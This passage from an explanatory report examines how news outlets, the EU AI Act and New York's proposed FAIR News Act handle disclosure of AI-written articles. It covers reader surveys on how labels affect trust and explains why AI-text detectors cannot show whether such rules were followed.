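In February 2026, Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up. The site's written policy already prohibited this, according to its *Editor's Note* (2026). An audit like RuntimeWire's would probably have missed the breach, as well as the invented quotation in *The New York Times*.

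In its *AI Editorial Policy* (2026), the science magazine Quanta bans stories drafted or edited with AI tools and promises to label any "substantial use" of generative AI in its articles, images or other media. The magazine concedes that "substantial use" is not a specific term, and says it will disclose creative uses "when we feel it is meaningful".

MSN, Microsoft's news portal, carries articles from many publishers. Microsoft's *MSN AI content policy* prohibits "unreviewed" AI content, with very limited exceptions, and publishers must guarantee by contract that they won't supply any. They may supply AI-written articles that a person has reviewed. Microsoft strongly recommends labeling those articles but does not require it.

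The policy uses itself as an example. If someone had generated it from a single prompt and published it untouched, it would count as unreviewed AI content, but it would be AI-assisted if a person had "reviewed, approved, and/or edited" it. Since approval alone is enough, the prohibited and permitted versions could be identical.

The table shows how these policies apply to two articles that Pangram might well score similarly. An editor reads and approves both articles.

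| Policy | A reporter writes a draft and a chatbot rewords it | A chatbot writes a draft from a reporter's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Undark | Banned as line-editing, unless the changes are light enough to be copy-editing | Banned |
| Ars Technica | Allowed only if the reporter makes each change herself | Banned |
| Quanta Magazine | Banned | Banned |
| Microsoft (MSN) | Allowed, label recommended | Allowed, label recommended |

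A policy that requires a label only for "substantial" AI use is harder to put in such a table. Suppose a chatbot writes 350 words of background for a 600-word report on a school budget, and a reporter who attended the meeting writes the other 250 words, describing the vote and the argument before it. The AI share is 58%, so RuntimeWire would flag the article. An editor who counts words would call the AI use substantial, but one who considers where the news came from would not. Both readings fit the policy, so a flagged article without a label may still comply with it.

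### What readers say they want

The best evidence on American readers is a survey by the University of Minnesota and the Poynter Institute, which Toff (2025) describes in *As newsrooms look to innovate with AI, Americans remain skeptical and distrusting*. The research organisation NORC questioned 1,128 adults from 6 to 10 March 2025. It drew them from a panel of randomly selected households and weighted the answers to match the population.

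MediaPost's *The Specter Of AI* reports that 72% of respondents think it is important for an outlet to disclose when AI writes the text of a news story, and 52% think it is very important. Nearly as many think disclosure is important when AI is used for editing photographs (71%), translation (69%) or infographics (68%). Respondents wanted disclosure even when reporters and editors had verified the AI's output.

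People who know how journalism works were the most likely to want disclosure. Of those who scored highest on a quiz about journalism, 85% to 90% considered disclosure somewhat or very important, compared with just over half of those who scored lowest. Toff suggests that the low scorers may know less about the work that goes into a news story.

On AI in newsrooms generally, 58% wanted outlets to set clear ethical guidelines before using it, a fifth said outlets should never use it, and 2% preferred that they experiment even at the risk of mistakes.

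Trusting News, a non-profit that trains journalists, found a higher figure, with 94% in favour of disclosure. Newsrooms collected more than 6,000 responses from their own communities in July and August 2024, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Readers say they want journalists to disclose AI use*. People who choose to answer a newsroom's questions about AI probably care more about it than most, so 72% is the safer estimate for the public.

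### What happens when an outlet adds a label

Trusting News then worked with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota to see how readers react to actual labels. Ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland added disclosures to real stories and invited readers to take a survey. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that 42% said the label made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said it made them more likely to.

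Those respondents were not typical, since about 92% were white and 80% had at least a bachelor's degree. They also judged the label's effect on themselves, and no comparison group read the same story without the label.

Two experiments dealt with both problems better by using a roughly representative sample of Americans and comparing people who saw a label with people who read the same story without one. One attributed its stories to a made-up news organisation, and the other used real articles from Swiss Info and *USA Today*.

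| AI use described in the label | News organisation | Trust compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing interviews | Made-up | Small fall, statistically significant |
| Analysing documents | Made-up | Small fall, statistically significant |
| Writing a first draft that a person then edited | Made-up | Fall, not statistically significant |
| Summarising the story | Real | Fall, not statistically significant |
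| Translating the story | Real | Almost no difference |

The penalty therefore seems smaller than the 42% suggests. The table does not prove that people mind transcription more than drafting, because a fall that misses statistical significance can be about as large as one that reaches it. Real brands may also soften the reaction, though the second experiment changed several other things, including a link to the organisation's AI policy.

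An earlier experiment by Toff and Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute found the same conflict. According to Editor & Publisher, an overwhelming majority of readers wanted labels, but labels hurt the outlets that used them.

More detailed labels helped a little. In the experiment with the made-up organisation, some labels said only that AI was used, while others added how, whether a person had checked the result, and why. Confidence in the organisation rose with each addition, but it was highest among people who saw no label or a label saying that no AI was used.

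Placement affected whether people saw the label. More than 80% noticed one at the bottom of the article or in the sidebar. When readers had to move the cursor over an icon to see the text, 44% noticed it, and only 26% did on translated stories. Trusting News suggests that a label readers have to click on may be a "happy medium", since it offers the information without attracting unwanted attention. But if such a label protects trust because most people miss it, it doesn't inform most readers.

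### Why this discourages disclosure

Suppose an outlet cares only about its readers' trust. Call the trust it loses through a label *c*, the trust it would lose if someone exposed its hidden AI use *L*, and the chance of exposure *q*. Silence then costs *q* × *L* on average, so the outlet should disclose only if

*q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that being caught using AI without disclosing it hurts an outlet 20 times as much as labeling its AI-written articles. Silence is then the better choice unless the chance of being caught is above one in 20. This hypothetical shows why an editor can fully agree with a journalism ethics code and still hesitate to label articles. Labeling them loses her some readers' trust, while a rival that uses AI just as heavily and says nothing keeps it.

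Detectors raise *q* because anyone can paste an article into Pangram, as the economist Claudia Sahm did with Druckenmiller's column. A common rule could also help, because rivals would have to label their articles too, although readers might then trust all of them less.

Lynn Walsh of Trusting News told WYSO (2026), an Ohio radio station, that she was disappointed by the loss of trust. Her organisation still advises journalists to disclose their use of AI, because people have asked for this and don't want to be tricked.

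A loss of trust isn't always bad, though. The Maryland fact-check found many more errors in AI-labelled articles, so a reader who becomes more careful after seeing that a chatbot drafted an article is using the label sensibly. It is harder to justify the loss of trust when a reporter discloses only that software transcribed her interviews, since that had no effect on the wording and may have made her quotations more accurate.

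### The European Union's rule

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to organisations that use an AI system ("deployers"), such as a newspaper with a chatbot. They must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives politics, public administration, the justice system and public health as examples of such matters.

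The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Ropes & Gray calls "genuine human review" the main way to avoid the duty.

The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms. People often think it was delayed because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed other parts of the Act, including many duties for high-risk AI systems. The amendment also gave some companies more time to comply with Article 50(2), which requires providers of AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, points out that this delay did not extend to the other transparency duties.

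Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Cobalt, and that deadline has also passed. Publishers don't have to label text that was in circulation before 2 August, although the European Commission recommends marking older content where technically feasible. The Commission adopted guidelines on this article of the law on 20 July, and there is a voluntary code of practice.

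For most newspapers, the exception matters more than the rule. A German newspaper can publish a chatbot's report on a court judgment without a label if an editor reads it and the paper takes responsibility for it, but the paper must label the report if its system publishes it automatically. The rule probably doesn't cover a chatbot's article about dog breeds, whether or not an editor reads it.

The Italian site Redazione Zero appears to meet only one of the two conditions, because its publisher accepts responsibility for the articles but nobody reviews them. Its political stories would therefore need a label.

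The exception also covers AI text that journalists have checked, which Americans told the Minnesota researchers they want disclosed. If European readers feel the same way, the law requires less disclosure than they want. They also can't infer from a missing label that a person wrote the article.

### New York's bill

The United States has nothing equivalent in force for newsrooms. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act, 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

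The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous label at the top of any news content available in the state if generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" it. Audio would need a spoken notice at the start. The attorney general could ask a court to stop violations, and the court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The act's definition of "news media" includes newsletters, podcasts and entertainment programmes as well as newspapers.

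The bill would exempt content that is eligible for copyright registration, which could greatly narrow its reach. Copyright in the United States depends on human authorship, so an unedited chatbot article would normally not qualify, but one that a reporter has substantially rewritten might. This exemption is similar to the European exception, but it depends on how much a person contributed instead of whether a person reviewed the result.

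Unions are among the bill's main supporters. *New York Legislature Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated News* (Cox, 2026) reports that Susan DeCarava, who leads the NewsGuild of New York, calls it a first step towards holding media companies accountable for how they use AI. Cox's article itself ends with a disclosure that AI tools assisted and that Robert Cox directed and edited the work. If the law applied to the article, the notice would be in the wrong place, but Cox's editing might make the article exempt. Readers can't tell from the notice whether the tools checked the spelling or wrote the whole draft.

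R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) makes the strongest criticism of the bill. The think tank argues that the bill never defines "substantially", so editors would have to guess whether machine translation or a summary counts. They would also have to settle an unsettled copyright question for every article. A national paper can pay lawyers to do this, but a small one might label everything or give up useful tools. R Street also argues that the bill conflicts with Supreme Court decisions that keep the government out of editorial choices.

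The point about vagueness is persuasive, since Quanta Magazine could not define "substantially" for its own staff either. The effect on small newsrooms is less certain. Reporters read transcripts before using them in an article, and AI has hardly "substantially" created a story if the reporter used it only to transcribe and search.

The bill had not become law by 4 November 2026. That day, NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026) listed it among the bills that the advocacy group wanted Governor Kathy Hochul to approve, out of 388 awaiting her decision. Clark's *Full list* (2026) reports that she acted on 61 bills later that month, but there is no confirmed report of a decision on this one. The bill would take effect 60 days after becoming law, so even if Hochul had signed it on 5 November, it would not have taken effect until January 2027.

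Hochul vetoed a different AI bill in November, which some headlines make easy to confuse with the news bill. It would have required AI platforms to warn users that AI answers may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she considered it too broad and thought it might violate free-speech protections. That bill also passed almost unanimously, so the large majorities for the news bill don't guarantee her signature. The free-speech objection may be even stronger against a law about what newspapers must print.

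### Can a detector enforce disclosure?

A detector can help find articles that deserve a closer look, but it can't show whether an outlet should have labelled them, because the rules depend on facts that aren't in the text.

| Question | Rule that asks it | Can a detector answer it from the article? |
|---|---|---|
| Did a language model produce much of the wording? | All of them | Often, with some errors |
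| Was the AI use "substantial"? | Quanta Magazine, New York's bill | Only if someone first sets a threshold |
| Did a person review the article? | MSN, EU | No |
| Does someone hold editorial responsibility? | EU | No, though the website may name a publisher |
| Did a person contribute enough for copyright? | New York's bill | No |

A more accurate detector still couldn't show whether an editor had reviewed an article. Pangram gives an article the same score before and after an editor approves it unchanged, but that approval can make a prohibited article acceptable under MSN's rules. Machine-readable marks from AI companies may eventually identify AI text more reliably than Pangram does, but they won't show whether an editor read it either.

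The detector's results don't show whether the 193 undisclosed articles in the Maryland sample would need labels under the EU's rule if it applied to American newspapers. None would need a label if an editor had reviewed every one and the newspapers took responsibility for them. If nobody had reviewed any of them, all those that AI wrote on matters of public interest would need one.

Someone has to ask the outlet for evidence. New York's attorney general could issue subpoenas under the bill, and Microsoft can assess suspicious articles and suspend a publisher that breaks its contract. Either could use a detector to decide where to begin. The outlet could respond with an editor's marked-up draft or a record of corrections, which would be better evidence than RuntimeWire's timestamps and account events.

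Detectors are better suited to enforcing an outright ban on AI text, because the main question is then where the wording came from. Even so, if a detector flagged a freelancer's article, an editor at Undark would have to find out whether the writer had used AI for line-editing or for copy-editing, which the magazine allows.

RuntimeWire has not said how many of the 144 articles it flagged carried a label disclosing AI use. Some outlets may have told readers exactly how they used AI, and the flags alone would not distinguish them from outlets that hid it.
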